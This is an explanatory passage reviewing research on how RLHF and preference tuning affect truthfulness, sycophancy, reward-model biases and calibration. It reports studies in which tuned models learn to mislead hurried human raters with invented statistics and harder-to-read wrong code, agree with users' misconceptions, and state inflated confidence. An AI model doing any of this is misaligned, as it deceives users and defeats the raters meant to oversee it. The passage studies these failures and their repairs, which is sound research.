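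A better argument can have the same effect as an assertive tone. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured how often people accepted a model's wrong answers before and after RLHF. In the reading task, a small Llama 2 model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Raters had three minutes to decide which answer was right. They could consult the passage, but it was around 5,000 word-pieces long and would take most people about a quarter of an hour to read. In the programming task, students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge a program and could run it on their own test cases.

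The team trained the reading model against two reward models. One had learned from human judgements of arguments in this kind of task, and the other from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare two models' answers to their own prompts and vote for the better one. For programming, the team rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests of each problem, because a pilot study showed that the students mostly relied on a few simple tests.

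| Task and reward | Wrong answers accepted before RLHF | Wrong answers accepted after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

These figures cover only questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so they measure how convincing the errors were, not how common. RLHF barely changed the share of correct answers, but the share that raters approved rose by 6 to 14 percentage points.

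Raters on the reading task earned $3 for a right verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one, and they used their full three minutes with both versions, so lack of effort doesn't explain the result. But RLHF did change the model's arguments. Before it, the model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. Afterwards it argued more consistently, and its invented evidence was more believable. One rater accepted a wrong answer about academic publishing because of statistics the model had made up. The incorrect programs also became harder to read, and some passed every test that a rater wrote.

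There is now serious doubt about whether ordinary RLHF would have taught the model to do this. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the code and found bugs that made the training unrealistic. The code cut the stories so short that, by their estimate, 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model was not given the story, so it could not have recognised a right answer. The model therefore had little chance of learning to be right, but it could still learn to make its argument sound more plausible.

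Chandna and colleagues fixed these problems for the reading task with the general reward model. They also switched to the newer Llama 3.1 and had it reason step by step. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72% during RLHF, but had stayed near 50% in the original experiment. When they withheld the story again but kept the other changes, accuracy barely rose above chance, so most of the gain came from including the story.

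Wen's team responded that limiting the information is realistic because human judges often lack full information too, but they don't mention in their paper that the training withheld the story. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study or rerun the programming experiment, where the code had cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions. The original results are still good evidence that hurried raters accept many wrong answers, and more of them when the argument is better, but weak evidence that a well-built RLHF pipeline produces such arguments.

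### Giving raters more help

Telling raters to check sources is the cheapest remedy, but it seems weak by itself. Hosking and colleagues told their crowdworkers to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, and the crowdworkers still missed most of the errors. They earned £0.60 for each pair of outputs, at a median rate of more than £13 an hour, which implies that a typical pair took under three minutes. In that time they had to check two outputs for seven kinds of error, which left little time to search.

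Expertise also has limits. Wen and colleagues hired many teachers, writers and editors to rate the reading answers, yet the reading raters accepted at least 40% of the wrong answers even before the model was trained with RLHF. Careful readers can evidently get these questions right, because groups of three to five people with no time limit produced the official answers. Neither team compared experts with novices under the same conditions. Their results suggest that time matters a great deal but do not show how much expertise adds, and experts with plenty of time are the most expensive raters.

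Supplying the relevant source has better experimental support, although the judge in that experiment was a reward model, not a person. Chandna and colleagues raised accuracy well above chance by restoring the story to both the model and the reward model, so the experiment can't show how much of the gain came from better judging. Human raters would probably also do better with the right passage in front of them than with advice to find one, at least if the passage were short enough to read.

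An AI critic that points out possible errors could save raters time. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) found in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* that such critics help catch mistakes in AI-written code. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) found that debates between more persuasive models led to more truthful answers. But the critic may also be wrong. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) found that people can rely too heavily on a model's explanation when it is convincing but incorrect. Wen and colleagues point out that most tests of AI help for raters have not used subtle, misleading errors, the kind raters most need help with.

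### Whether raters prefer the correct answer

A rater may notice an error and still rank the answer highly for other reasons. Hosking and colleagues asked a separate group of crowdworkers to score outputs from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important, then estimated how much each kind of error lowered the score. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it most. Factual errors and misreporting the user's text lowered it much less, probably in part because crowdworkers overlooked so many errors. Training a model on such scores would usually reward an answer containing a mistake more than a refusal.

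Raters' preferences are especially likely to conflict with the truth when the user has already expressed an opinion. Researchers call a model sycophantic if it agrees with the user whether or not the user is right. This fault became widely known through an update to GPT-4o in April 2025. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found sycophancy in all five assistants they tested. When a user suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%, even though the user added "but I'm really not sure". All five assistants had been trained on human feedback, so the team looked for a cause in the preference data.

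"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" analysed 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a public collection of human preferences from Anthropic. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, and a logistic regression estimated how each feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred. Matching the user's beliefs and being truthful each raised that chance, other things being equal, and matching beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors. Each feature's effect was small, at most about 6 percentage points.

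In a second experiment, Sharma and colleagues used prompts in which a user states one of 266 misconceptions, such as that the sun is yellow when viewed from space, and asks for a comment. They compared three kinds of reply: a persuasive argument that the user is right, a bare correction such as "That seems wrong to me", and a correction that explains the mistake.

The reward model for Anthropic's assistant Claude 2 scored the persuasive falsehood above the bare correction for 95% of the misconceptions. It usually scored the explained correction above the falsehood, but for the hardest eighth of the misconceptions it scored the falsehood higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers also tended to prefer the explained corrections, though less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

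The 95% figure overstates the problem, because a bare correction neither explains the error nor gives the right answer, and a rater could reasonably mark it down as unhelpful. The 45% figure is more troubling, although it rests on only about 33 misconceptions. The experiment also made the crowdworkers' task deliberately hard. The team asked a model to deceive people, generated 4,096 attempts for each misconception, and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. The crowdworkers then had to judge the results without looking anything up.

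More recent work suggests that the bias towards agreement is small and depends on how the ratings were collected. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) studied three datasets of human preferences: HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment, which has annotators from five countries. An AI grader scored how far each answer agreed with the user and marked agreement as inappropriate if the user's claim needed correcting.

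| Share of all pairs | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred answer agreed more | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Preferred answer agreed less | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| Only the preferred answer agreed inappropriately | 8.8% | 10.9% | 6.6% |
| Only the rejected answer agreed inappropriately | 6.4% | 8.8% | 6.5% |

Preferred answers agreed with users more, but much of that agreement was appropriate. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data weaken the simple story that raters generally like flattery and so teach it to models. That seems right, but the bottom two rows still show a problem for accuracy. When exactly one of the two answers agreed inappropriately, raters chose it 58% of the time in HH-RLHF, 55% in Chatbot Arena and 50% in Community Alignment. If raters reliably preferred corrections, those figures would be well below 50%.

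Averages also hide large differences between kinds of claim. For mistaken moral or interpersonal claims, the more agreeable answer won 23.4 percentage points more often than it lost in Chatbot Arena, but lost slightly more often than it won in Community Alignment. Chatbot Arena's voters judged answers to their own prompts, while Community Alignment's annotators were taking part in a study of diverse values, which may have made them more willing to reward disagreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues therefore recommend using more representative groups of annotators and checking that a dataset doesn't reward agreement where the user needs correcting. They did not test whether either step makes a tuned model more accurate.

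All these counts depend on the AI grader. It matched two other AI graders only 71% and 78% of the time on whether an answer agreed inappropriately, and it found more cases than either of them. But all three graders found that preferred answers agreed with users more in every dataset.

### What a reward model learns from rankings

Reward models predict raters' choices only moderately well. In tests by Ouyang and colleagues, reward models for InstructGPT picked the preferred answer 72.4% of the time for raters whose rankings were in the training data, and 69.6% of the time for other raters. Guessing would score 50%. The raters agreed with one another only about as often, so a reward model could hardly have done much better. The small drop for new raters suggests that the models had mostly learned widely shared preferences.

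A regression that Sharma and colleagues fitted to 23 broad features predicted 71.3% of raters' choices in HH-RLHF, compared with about 72% for a reward model with 52 billion parameters. A reward model can therefore reach normal accuracy without any detailed knowledge of which claims are true. Truthfulness was one of the 23 features, however, so the reward model may still have taken truth into account.

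An accuracy of 72% does not show what kinds of mistakes make up the other 28%. Random mistakes would partly cancel out over many prompts, but a consistent mistake, such as overvaluing long answers, would push the tuned model in the same direction every time.

The best-known bias is towards longer answers. Singhal, Goyal and colleagues (2024), in *A Long Way to Go*, found that the length of answers correlated with raters' preferences. They also trained a model against a reward model built on votes from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. According to Wen and colleagues, the trained model learned to write long answers of lower quality. Hosking and colleagues found that human raters also preferred longer answers, up to the point where repetition became a problem. Longer answers have more room for false claims, as the rising number of wrong claims in FLAME's biographies showed.

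Long answers often differ from short ones in other ways too, so a correlation can't show which difference a reward model responds to. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) therefore used GPT-4o to exaggerate one feature of an answer, aiming to keep everything else the same. They then had it rewrite the result to remove that feature, so that both versions being compared had been through a rewrite. The features were length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. In the paper's example of jargon, the claim that exercise helps to maintain healthy blood pressure is reworded to say that it "facilitates hemodynamic homeostasis". The team tested four open-weight reward models on these pairs, and three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature.

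The reward models gave the higher score to the answer with more list formatting 89.5% of the time and to the wordier answer 60.1% of the time. Across all five features, their rankings differed from those of the majority of human judges in 39.4% of cases. The bias towards lists was the strongest, but it was also the one people shared most, and the rankings differed in only about 15% of cases. For jargon and vagueness, they differed in over 50% of cases, slightly more often than they would by chance.

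A model that learns to be vague may make fewer errors while telling the user less, because a statement such as "exercise supports health" is almost impossible to mark as false. TruthfulQA includes a separate score for informativeness to expose this problem.

Some of these biases came from small imbalances in the human rankings. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 pairs of answers from the reward models' training data. Raters had chosen the answer with list formatting 65.5% of the time when only one in the pair used it, and the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one used that. The reward models seem to have exaggerated such patterns. On the rewritten pairs, the five features had an average correlation of +0.36 with a reward model's choices and −0.12 with people's.

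The same team tried to correct the biases with extra training pairs. Each pair set an answer that raters had preferred against a rejected answer that GPT-4o had rewritten to exaggerate one of the features. The reward models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and they did about as well as before on a general test. Most of the improvement was on vagueness, where disagreement fell by 22.8 points, and jargon, where it fell by 17.1. Disagreement fell by only 3.4 points on length, and on flattery it rose from 40.6% to 44.4%, because the reward models already favoured flattery less than people did and the extra training pushed them further the same way. The team did not test chat models tuned with the corrected reward models, so it is unclear whether the correction would lead to more accurate answers.

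Replacing human raters with AI judges does not remove these biases. When Bharadwaj and colleagues tested three commercial chat models as judges, the models chose the more flattering answer roughly 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. This matters for recent open models such as OLMo 3, which learned partly from preferences that another model supplied.

### Raising the score without being right

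A reward model can rank most answers correctly and still push the model trained against it towards bad ones. Training favours the highest-scoring answers, and some of those are the ones the reward model overrates most. Beyond some point, the score keeps rising while the quality it is supposed to measure gets worse, which researchers call over-optimisation.

Suppose an SFT model gives three kinds of answer to a question. It gives a careless wrong answer 60% of the time and the true answer 39% of the time. In the remaining 1% of cases it gives a wrong answer backed by invented statistics. The reward model scores these answers 0, 2 and 3. It overrates the third kind, perhaps because raters rarely saw such an answer or believed the statistics when they did. The formula for the optimum of RLHF, in which a smaller β means stronger optimisation, then gives these results:

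| β | True answer | Wrong answer with invented statistics | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tuning | 39% | 1% | 0.81 |
| 1 | 78% | 5% | 1.73 |
| 0.5 | 82% | 16% | 2.11 |
| 0.25 | 42% | 58% | 2.58 |
| 0.2 | 21% | 79% | 2.79 |

Moderate tuning more than doubles the model's accuracy, because true answers replace careless errors. Once those errors are almost gone, the score can rise further only if invented statistics replace true answers. With β at 0.2, the model is less accurate than before tuning, but its average score is the highest in the table.

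The reward model in this example would correctly rank 98% of the pairs in an ordinary test, where each pair has one true and one false answer sampled from the SFT model. But the test would hardly ever include the kind of false answer that the reward model prefers, because that kind is rare until tuning makes it common.

Experiments with real models have given more mixed results. One simple way to optimise against a reward model is best-of-N sampling, in which a model writes N answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. Sharma and colleagues sampled up to 32 answers from a version of Claude 1.3 and found that using Claude 2's reward model to pick among them reduced two of the three kinds of sycophancy they measured. During reinforcement learning, however, Claude 2 became more likely to adapt its feedback to the user's opinion and to repeat users' mistakes. Some sycophancy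 was present before reinforcement learning began, so RLHF was not its only source.

The team ran a harder version of the test with the misconceptions, using a model that they had instructed to argue for the false claim. When the reward model selected from 4,096 answers for each of the hardest misconceptions, about 75% of the selected answers were sycophantic. An ideal judge, which picked a truthful answer whenever there was one, would have selected a sycophantic answer only about 25% of the time. So for about half of these misconceptions, a truthful answer was available but the reward model gave a false one a higher score. Across all the misconceptions, selection by the reward model still reduced sycophancy compared with taking an answer at random. Its scores favoured the truth too weakly in this test, which is a different problem from over-optimisation.

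Sharma and colleagues also tried placing a request for truthful answers at the start of the conversation that the reward model scored. The reward model then selected somewhat fewer sycophantic answers, without any new ratings or training.

In a controlled experiment, Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested how the criteria behind a reward affect the tuned model. They trained a small Llama model on an AI judge's scores, using written criteria that stressed one value, such as empathy or customer focus, and trained the same model again with criteria that stressed the opposite. The customer-focus criteria included penalising answers that "prioritize abstract accuracy over the user's experience". After 1,000 training steps, the models trained on the emphasised values agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often than those trained on the opposites. The effect was modest, even though the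 team had picked values that seemed likely to encourage sycophancy. Randomly chosen values had effects in both directions.

Developers can limit over-optimisation by keeping β high or by stopping training early, but to know when to stop, they need a measure other than the reward model's score. In the original reading experiment, the score rose while accuracy stayed about the same. When Chandna and colleagues gave both models the full story, the score and accuracy rose together. A set of questions with known answers would have distinguished the two runs, but the score alone would not. Some developers also make a fact check part of the reward.

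## What preference tuning does to calibration

Two models that each get 90% of questions right can differ greatly in usefulness. If one has low confidence in most of its wrong answers, people can check its low-confidence answers and rely on the rest. If the other is equally confident in every answer, people can't use its confidence to decide which ones to check. On short questions, base models' confidence usually roughly matches their accuracy, while the chat models built on them are usually overconfident. Preference tuning is one cause of this change, but supervised fine-tuning can also contribute.

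### Measuring calibration

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy over many answers, so that 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) gives the example of a model that has 70% confidence in every answer and gets 70% of them right. This model is perfectly calibrated, but nobody could use its confidence to pick out the wrong answers.

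The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort a model's answers into bins by confidence and find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin. They then average the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers:

ECE = Σ (answers in bin / all answers) · |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

Suppose a model answers 100 questions with these results:

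| Confidence | Answers | Average confidence | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 60% | 20 | 40% | 9 | 45% | 5 points |
| 60–80% | 30 | 70% | 18 | 60% | 10 points |
| Above 80% | 50 | 95% | 40 | 80% | 15 points |

The ECE is 0.2 × 5 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.5 × 15 = 11.5 percentage points, which most papers would write as 0.115. This model is slightly underconfident in the lowest bin and overconfident in the other two. ECE doesn't show the direction of a gap, so papers often plot accuracy against confidence as well. A calibrated model's points lie on the plot's diagonal, and an overconfident model's fall below it.

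The model in the table would have an ECE of zero if it gave every answer a confidence of 67%, its overall accuracy, but its confidence would then no longer show which answers were more likely to be right. The Brier score penalises this loss of information. It is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. The model would score 0.216 if every answer had its bin's average confidence, compared with 0.221 if every answer had a confidence of 67%.

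A company that wants staff to review the least certain tenth of a model's answers only needs the confidence scores to rank wrong answers below right ones. The scores themselves don't have to be accurate. Calibration matters when someone acts on the score itself, for example by letting a system proceed without review when its confidence is above 95%.

ECE figures are safest to compare within a single paper, because papers differ in how they draw the bins and in whether they count every option or only the one the model chose.

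### Three kinds of confidence

At least three methods can produce a confidence figure from a language model, and they can give different results. The first uses the probability the model assigns to the text of its answer. The second uses the share of repeated samples that have the same meaning. The third uses the model's stated confidence when asked how sure it is.

Suppose that, when asked for the capital of France, a model answers "Paris" 50% of the time, "It's Paris" 30% of the time and "The capital of France is Paris" 15% of the time. Its most likely text has a probability of 50%, but 95% of its answers name Paris. If asked for its confidence, it might write "100%".

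Many calibration studies use multiple-choice tests, partly because each answer is a single letter and differences in wording don't matter. For open questions, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, sampled 50 answers per question and used another model to group them by meaning where the wording varied. They measured the tested model's confidence as the share of answers in the largest group.

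A model states its confidence in generated text, and nothing forces that text to match the model's probabilities. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a prompt that says a biased coin lands heads 70% of the time. A model can repeat the figure correctly, but when it simulates the coin, the probabilities it assigns to heads and tails don't match that figure.

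People who use a chat assistant normally see only the wording of its answers. Organisations that build software on a model can also use its probabilities if the vendor supplies them, or can sample repeatedly and pay for each sample.

### Why tuning sharpens probabilities

The optimum of the RLHF objective multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(r/β), where r is the answer's score and β sets the penalty for drifting from the starting model. Suppose the starting model gives one answer 60% and another 40%, and the first scores 1 point higher because raters like its style. If β is 0.5, the first answer's odds are multiplied by exp(2), or about 7.4. They go from 1.5 to 1 to about 11 to 1, so its probability rises to 92%.

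The model has learned nothing about the fact from tuning. If it was calibrated before, the first answer is right on 60% of such questions both before and after tuning, so the tuned model is 32 points overconfident.

Some of the rise would be justified if true answers tended to score higher. By Bayes' rule, a 1-point lead should multiply the odds by how many times more likely that lead is if the answer is true than if it is false. Tuning multiplies them by exp(1/β), however strong the evidence is. Tuning preserves calibration if the two factors match, but developers choose β to control drift, so there is no particular reason to expect a match.

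Under the Bradley–Terry rule, a 1-point lead means that 73% of raters would prefer the first answer, or odds of 2.7 to 1. With β at 0.5, tuning squares that factor to 7.4, so a moderate preference among raters produces a large change in the model's confidence.

Sharpening of this kind can resemble a change in sampling temperature, a setting that controls how varied a model's output is. Temperature T raises every probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one, so a temperature below 1 makes likely answers likelier. Suppose that scores rise in line with the log of the original probability, so that r = c · log π_ref plus a constant for each prompt. The optimum then becomes:

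π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)^(1 + c/β)

This is exactly what the starting model would produce at temperature 1/(1 + c/β). In the example, c is about 2.5 and the exponent, 1 + c/β, is about 5.9. Applying a temperature of 5.9 to the tuned model would therefore restore the original 60% and 40%.

The repair fails if raters favour the answer that was originally less likely. With the same 1-point lead, that answer goes from 40% to 83%, and a temperature of 5.9 brings it down only to 57%. No temperature could bring it below 50%, because temperature never changes which answer is most likely.

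These figures are only an illustration. Real training approximates the optimum, and real scores don't follow the log of the original probability exactly. Experiments are needed to find out how well a single temperature works on an actual model.

### Evidence from tuned models

OpenAI plotted GPT-4's calibration on a subset of MMLU, a multiple-choice test that covers 57 subjects, before and after tuning. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* describes the base model as highly calibrated and says that the later training hurt calibration significantly. GPT-4's average exam score barely changed with RLHF, which is consistent with tuning making the probabilities sharper without adding knowledge, although the exams and MMLU are different tests. The plots compare only the base model with the finished one, so they can't separate the effect of SFT from that of RLHF.

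Few developers have published anything similar since. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public reports on nine recent models or model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results in any of them. They present this as an illustration and say they may have missed isolated cases.

An earlier experiment at Anthropic suggested that the damage from RLHF could be easy to undo. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) mainly studied base models, the largest with 52 billion parameters. The large ones were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions with lettered options. They were less well calibrated when "none of the above" replaced one of the options, so even a base model's calibration depends on the format of the question.

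The team also tested a model tuned with RLHF to be helpful and harmless. It looked very poorly calibrated, but raising the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed this on three tests. If RLHF had only lowered the base model's temperature, a correction of 2.5 would mean it had raised 60% confidence on a two-option question to 73%, and 80% to 97%.

The same temperature improved calibration on all three tests, which is stronger evidence than the improvement on any one of them, because a separate setting for each test could have hidden different kinds of damage. Kadavath and colleagues also cite an earlier finding that RLHF models scored about the same on gender bias as a base model at a lower temperature. But they call their calibration test a quick experiment and warn that more intensive reinforcement learning might cause distortions that adjusting the temperature can't repair.

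Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, reached a different conclusion about the cause. They took Meta's LLaMA-7B through both stages of tuning and found that SFT caused most of the damage to calibration. They tested the model on MMLU, on predicting the next piece of ordinary text, and on predicting the first piece of a name in text from Wikipedia. For SFT they used either Alpaca, a set of instructions and answers that an OpenAI model had generated, or human-written conversations from Open Assistant.

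Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) generally raised expected calibration error (ECE). Training on Alpaca did more harm than training on Open Assistant, and the harm usually grew with a second and third pass through the same data. It was smaller with LoRA, which leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small set of extra ones. On MMLU, one pass through the Open Assistant data improved calibration, but further passes made it worse.

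Zhu and colleagues applied RLHF to the model they had tuned on Alpaca, and ECE did not rise significantly further. This is weak evidence that RLHF is harmless to calibration. GPT-4 supplied the rankings, so the experiment did not involve human preferences directly. The team also used LoRA for this stage, which had also limited the damage from SFT, and the starting model was already poorly calibrated.

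Nakkiran and colleagues found a larger change at the preference stage. They ran more than 650 tests on open-weight models with up to 72 billion parameters, using trivia, hard factual questions and mathematics problems. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, but many of the chat versions were overconfident. Larger base models were no better calibrated than smaller ones.

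For one base model, Mistral 7B, the team could also compare a version trained with SFT alone to one trained with SFT and then DPO. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, while the base and SFT versions were better calibrated. This comparison is cleaner than most because the versions share a base model, but it covers only one base model and tests DPO rather than RLHF with a separate reward model.

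More recent figures show how large the total change can be. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) tested six open-weight models on MMLU. They ran each tuned model with and without the chat format, which marks some of the text as the user's and some as the assistant's. The ECEs, in percentage points, were:

| Model | Base | Tuned, without chat format | Tuned, with chat format |
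|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.6 | 11.8 | 16.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5.7 | 8.0 | 10.9 |
| Qwen3 4B | 4.3 | 24.0 | 24.2 |
| Qwen3 30B | 4.0 | 11.3 | 13.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6.2 | 38.4 | 42.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 10.3 | 22.3 | 24.5 |

Tuning raised ECE by 13.1 points on average, and the chat format added another 2.7. Accuracy also rose, by 3.7 and 1.1 points respectively, but the tuned models' confidence became a much less reliable guide to which answers were correct. Within each family, calibration worsened more in the smaller model. As with GPT-4, these figures combine the effects of every training stage after the base model.

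### Why the loss matters

Nakkiran and colleagues attribute their results to the loss, the penalty that training is designed to minimise. A loss is proper if a model minimises its average penalty by giving each outcome its true probability. Base training and SFT both use log loss, which is proper. Its penalty is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the text in the training data.

If an answer is right 60% of the time, a model that gives it a probability of 60% has an average log loss of 0.67, while one that gives it 92% has an average loss of more than 1. The second model could reduce its loss by lowering its confidence on all such questions. Training on a vast amount of text should make such an easy improvement, so a base model ought to end up roughly calibrated even though nobody trained it to be.

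The team proves part of this argument, that a model is perfectly calibrated, in their sense, exactly when no adjustment based on its confidence alone would lower its loss. Their claim that base training finds such adjustments rests on weaker mathematical results and on experiments.

To adjust its confidence from the first word onwards, a model must also be able to predict from the question alone how often it will give each answer. This is plausible when the question asks for a capital city, but less so when it requires a long calculation. When base models reasoned step by step through mathematics problems, they became underconfident. On school-level problems, their most common answer was almost always right, but many samples reached a different one.

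RLHF replaces log loss with a score to maximise. Without the penalty for drifting from the original model, the best strategy would be to give the highest-scoring answer every time, however uncertain the facts. DPO uses a log loss, but for predicting which of two answers a rater would prefer. A model can predict those choices well and still give the answers the wrong probabilities. In theory, then, preference tuning doesn't have to harm calibration, but there is no longer the same reason to expect good calibration afterwards.

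### Which stage does the damage

Zhu's team and Nakkiran's disagree less than they appear to, because log loss protects calibration only while the loss keeps falling on new questions. A model trained repeatedly on a small set of examples can reduce its loss on them by becoming too sure of its answers, while its loss on other questions rises. Nakkiran and colleagues make this point about image classifiers, which are often overconfident because developers keep training them after the loss on new data has begun to rise.

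Three passes over Alpaca may have had the same effect on LLaMA-7B. This would explain why the damage grew with each pass and why LoRA, which limits how much the model can change, reduced it. SFT on unfamiliar facts could add to the problem, since it trains the model to give high probability to claims it has no basis for. Both effects come from the choice of data or the length of training, and SFT does not inevitably produce them.

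The two teams also measured confidence differently. Zhu and colleagues used the probability of the next piece of text, while Nakkiran and colleagues used agreement in meaning among samples. A stage of training could change how a model words its answers without changing how often it gives the same answer, which would raise or lower only the confidence that Zhu and colleagues measured.

In *The Alignment Paradox*, the share of Tülu 3's most confident answers that were right fell from 96% in the base model to 88% after direct preference optimisation. About half of that fall came during supervised fine-tuning, which suggests that both stages made the model's confidence less reliable. These figures cover only the most confident answers, so they can't be used to calculate the expected calibration error.

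Both stages can probably make a model overconfident, in proportions that depend on the data and the length of training. The theoretical case against preference tuning is stronger because its objective gives a direct reason for sharpening the model's output probabilities. The experiments are too few and too different to show how much of a typical chat model's overconfidence comes from each stage.

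### Confidence stated in words

If tuning distorts the probabilities a model assigns to its answers, users can instead ask the model to state its confidence as a number. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Just Ask for Calibration* on models tuned with human feedback, including ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude. On trivia questions, science questions and TruthfulQA, the models' stated confidence was typically better calibrated than their probabilities, often with about half the expected calibration error (ECE). The method also works when a vendor withholds probabilities.

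A large calibration error can still be large after it is halved. Hu and colleagues note that stated confidence exceeded accuracy in every model the original study tested on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions.

Preference tuning can also affect stated confidence directly. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) found that the reward models used in RLHF tend to give higher scores to answers with high stated confidence, regardless of quality. A language model trained against such a reward model can raise its score by stating higher confidence. Human raters may be one source of this bias, since crowdworkers in an earlier experiment noticed fewer errors in assertive answers. In the 2024 paper, correcting the reward during training reduced overconfidence with little effect on the model's other abilities.

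A model's confidence in an answer also depends on who appears to have given it. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense showed models a question with a proposed answer and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. The same answer appeared as the assistant's own reply in one version of the test and as part of the user's message in the other.

They measured confidence by asking for a percentage, by asking for a choice between seven phrases from "very low" to "very high", and by reading off the probability of "true" when they asked whether the answer was correct. The table gives the increases, in percentage points, when the answer appeared to be the model's own:

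| Way of measuring confidence | Confidence, six open-weight models | ECE, six open-weight models | Confidence, GPT-5.2 | ECE, GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "true" | 15.8 | 9.8 | 7.6 | 7.7 |
| Percentage | 18.1 | 17.9 | 11.2 | 8.7 |
| Phrase | 26.8 | 26.1 | 22.2 | 11.3 |

Sycophancy would produce the opposite result, since a sycophantic model should be surer of an answer that comes from the user. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that the models behave as if having given an answer were evidence that it is right. The effect also appeared on mathematics problems, TruthfulQA and a version of MMLU without answer options, although it was negligible for some models.

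The confidence figures were too high in either position. The team asked about each of a question's four options in turn, and because only one can be right, the four figures should add up to about 100%. Depending on the method, the totals averaged between 198% and 315% when the answers appeared to be the model's own, and between 135% and 243% when they appeared to be the user's.

These results seem to conflict with those of Tian and colleagues. When the tuned Llama 3.1 8B was asked for percentages in the ordinary chat format, those percentages had an ECE of 51 points, compared with 17 for its probabilities on the same test. But the percentage test made the model rate every option, three-quarters of which were wrong, so a habit of giving high numbers greatly increased the ECE. An application would normally ask only about the answer the model had chosen. The newer study therefore doesn't overturn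 the older one, but it suggests that a stated percentage depends less on whether the answer is correct than one would hope.

Stated confidence was also better calibrated in the base models than in the tuned ones, for all six models and all three methods. Asking a tuned model to state its confidence as a number may improve on its distorted probabilities, but it doesn't restore the base model's calibration.

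### Repairs after tuning

An organisation can correct a model's confidence without repeating its preference tuning. The methods differ mainly in how much access they need:

| Repair | Access needed | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | Probabilities of the answers | Questions with known answers |
| Dual-Align | Internal workings of the tuned model and its base model | Questions without answers |
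| Calibration-aware fine-tuning | Ability to train the model | Examples from the field of use |
| Presenting the answer as the user's | Ordinary chat access | None |

Temperature scaling is the simplest of the methods that use probabilities. Before a model turns its raw scores for the possible answers into probabilities, one divides them all by a number τ:

p_j = exp(z_j/τ) / Σ_k exp(z_k/τ)

Here z_j is the raw score for answer j. A τ above 1 makes the probabilities more even. The developer chooses the τ that best fits a set of questions with known answers. Since the most likely answer stays the same, the correction doesn't affect accuracy on a multiple-choice test. The correction can't help when a model has become surer of the wrong one of two answers, as the example with 40% and 57% showed.

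Known answers can be expensive to obtain in specialised fields, so some researchers use the base model as a guide instead. They can choose the temperature that brings the tuned model's probabilities closest to the base model's, but this works badly when the two models choose different answers, because the tuned model's confidence in its new answer may be justified. Matching the base model would then make the tuned model underconfident. An earlier method called DACA avoided this problem by using only the questions on which both models agreed.

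*Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared the internal processing of tuned and base models. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and researchers can calculate provisional probabilities for the answers after each layer. When the tuned and base models chose the same answer, these probabilities stayed similar through the layers, but the tuned model ended up more confident. When they chose different answers, the probabilities diverged sharply at a middle layer.

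Their method, Dual-Align, learns a single temperature from both kinds of question. Where the models' workings stay similar, it mainly matches their final probabilities. Where the workings diverge sharply, it gives more weight to matching how evenly support for the chosen answer is spread over the later layers. Once the temperature is set, the base model is no longer needed.

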